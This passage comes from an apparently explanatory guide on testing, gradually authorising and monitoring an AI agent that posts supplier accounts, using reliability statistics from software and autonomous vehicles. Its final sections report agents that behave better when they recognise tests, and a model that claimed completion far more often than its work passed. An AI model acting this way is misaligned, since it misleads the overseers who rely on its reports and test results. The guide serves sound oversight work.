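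The checkpoint must also be able to stop the work. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the agent carries on, from a gate, which blocks the next action. A team can check which it has by rejecting a test payment and seeing whether it still goes through.

### When the agent and the checker fail together

The calculation fails if the checker misses the errors that the agent makes. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of accounts and the checker catches 95% of planted errors. If it did equally well on the agent's own errors, 0.1% of accounts would go through wrong. But if a quarter of the agent's failures come from faint scans that the checker also misreads, and it misses all of those, nearly 0.6% of accounts go through wrong. If the checker misses every account that the agent gets wrong, the rate is 2%, the same as without the checker.

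Software engineers once hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written separately still tend to fail on the same ones. A second language model that reads the same statement is likely to make the same mistakes as the first, perhaps more so if it is the same model with different instructions.

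Testing the checker only on the agent's real failures would avoid the doubt about planted errors, but it would take almost as many runs as testing the whole process directly. To show a 95% catch rate, the checker has to catch 59 failures out of 59, and at a failure rate of 2%, collecting that many takes about 2,950 runs. Most of the saving therefore comes from planting errors, which have to resemble real ones. Errors made by earlier versions of the agent are a good source.

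The best checks use different information from the agent's. A program can compare ledger totals with the bank's record, and the supplier can confirm the closing balance. The agent's report that it has finished is not a check. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs on coding tasks. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external test.

### Approval in stages

Live work can supply evidence that no test contains, and a company can limit the harm by expanding the agent's permission gradually.

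| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running without effect | Works on each new account beside the clerk, but posts nothing | Success on current accounts, with their real mix and formats |
| Reviewed operation | Posts an account once the accountant approves it | Suppliers' replies, the effect of earlier entries on later work, and the reviewer's catch rate |
| Small unreviewed share | Handles four of the week's forty accounts alone, with audits afterwards | Success without a reviewer, and how long errors take to surface |
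| Expansion | Handles more accounts, then further kinds of account | Rarer failures, seasonal work and slow changes |

At forty accounts a week, parallel running can supply 149 clean accounts in about four weeks. The team has to investigate every disagreement between agent and clerk, because the error may be the clerk's. During reviewed operation, the team should score the agent's work before the accountant corrects it.

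In the third stage, an agent that handles four accounts a week and fails on 2% of them would cause about one uncaught error every twelve weeks. The team can audit every account at first and a random sample later. It should choose the sample after the runs have finished, so that nobody can treat the audited accounts differently.

The audit record should state what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which record only success or failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Its example is a driverless car's monitor, which can brake needlessly or fail to brake when needed. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have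 happened. A checkpoint that blocks a payment raises the same question, so the team should work out whether the payment was wrong before it counts the block as a caught error.

Salako and Muhammad also describe *confidence bootstrapping*, in which the evidence so far determines how much the operator may risk next. In a simple version based on Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator who wants a 90% chance of no failure in the next batch can make it one ninth as large as the clean record so far. After 160 clean accounts, the next batch can be 17 accounts. A company that can absorb an occasional $2,000 error can expand faster, while one that can't should probably keep the checkpoint.

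Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, judging each class on its own evidence, and keeping some actions under human approval permanently. A good record of posting entries is weak evidence of how the agent will negotiate with suppliers. Similarly, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing self-driving cars, keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and updates it as evidence arrives.

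### Why old successes don't carry over

Suppose an agent completes 300 accounts without a failure, the company installs a new model, and the new version completes another 20, also without a failure. The lower confidence bound on the success rate is 99% if all 320 results are pooled, but 86% if only the new version's results are counted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence come from the same software version and that each new version undergo some road testing.

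Discarding the old version's record may waste information, but the record's value depends on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse, but about 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. The second figure is more than the old version needed in the first place, because the strong prior confidence applied to the old version and an 80% belief that the new one is no worse is a poor replacement for it.

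A new workload raises the same problem even if the agent stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Even with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A company moving its agent from small accounts to large ones has less reason for such confidence, because the new cases are probably harder. The simplest sound rule for approval is to count only runs by the current version on the current kind of work.

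### Withdrawal and retesting

The company should decide in advance what will end or reduce the agent's permission.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, harness, tool, instructions or permissions | Return to reviewed operation and repeat the test |
| Longer cases or a new kind of account | Give them to a person until the agent passes a test on them |
| Breach of a hard gate | Withdraw the agent at once |
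| More failures than a preset number | Return to full review until the team finds the cause |
| A checkpoint or spending limit stops working | Stop every action that relied on it |

To detect rising failures, the team might audit ten of the forty accounts each week and return to full review if any block of 50 audits contains three or more failures. An agent that still succeeds 99% of the time would trigger full review in about 1.4% of blocks, which gives a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of ten blocks. If the agent's failure rate rose to 5%, each block would have only a 46% chance of triggering full review. A block takes five weeks to complete, and in that time the agent would get about ten accounts wrong.

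Audits are therefore too slow to be the only way to detect problems. The team should also watch signals that every run produces, such as the number of steps, the share of accounts that the agent hands to a person, and the number of entries that staff later reverse. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, even if the audits have found nothing.

### If the agent recognises a test

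Developers and outside testers had seen signs of test recognition before OpenAI reported them in GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. In 2025, they reported that leading models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that a task looked like an evaluation, and that some models behaved better when they did. These signs show that models recognise some tests, but not how often, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

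Test results can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises the tests. Suppose an agent completes 149 runs without a false report, but recognises 119 of them as tests and is always honest when it does. Only the other 30 are evidence of its honesty in service, and they support a rate of 90%, not 98%. More runs of the same kind won't help if the agent recognises them all. This matters most for conduct, such as skipping a check or exceeding its authority, and less for ability, because suspecting a test won't help an agent read a scan that is too faint for it.

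Live work helps because the accounts, suppliers and consequences are real. The team can compare how often the agent skips a required check in live logs and in test logs. If it skips clearly more often in live work, the test results overstate its reliability. Parallel running gives weaker evidence on this point if the agent can see that its entries never reach the ledger. OpenAI paused its long-running model after monitored use exposed failures that its tests had missed. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it now combines testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

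But live evidence can't establish very low failure rates either. A year of 2,000 accounts, all audited and correct, is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 670. An agent may also behave well because it expects an audit, and a situation that would lead it to misbehave may not arise for years.
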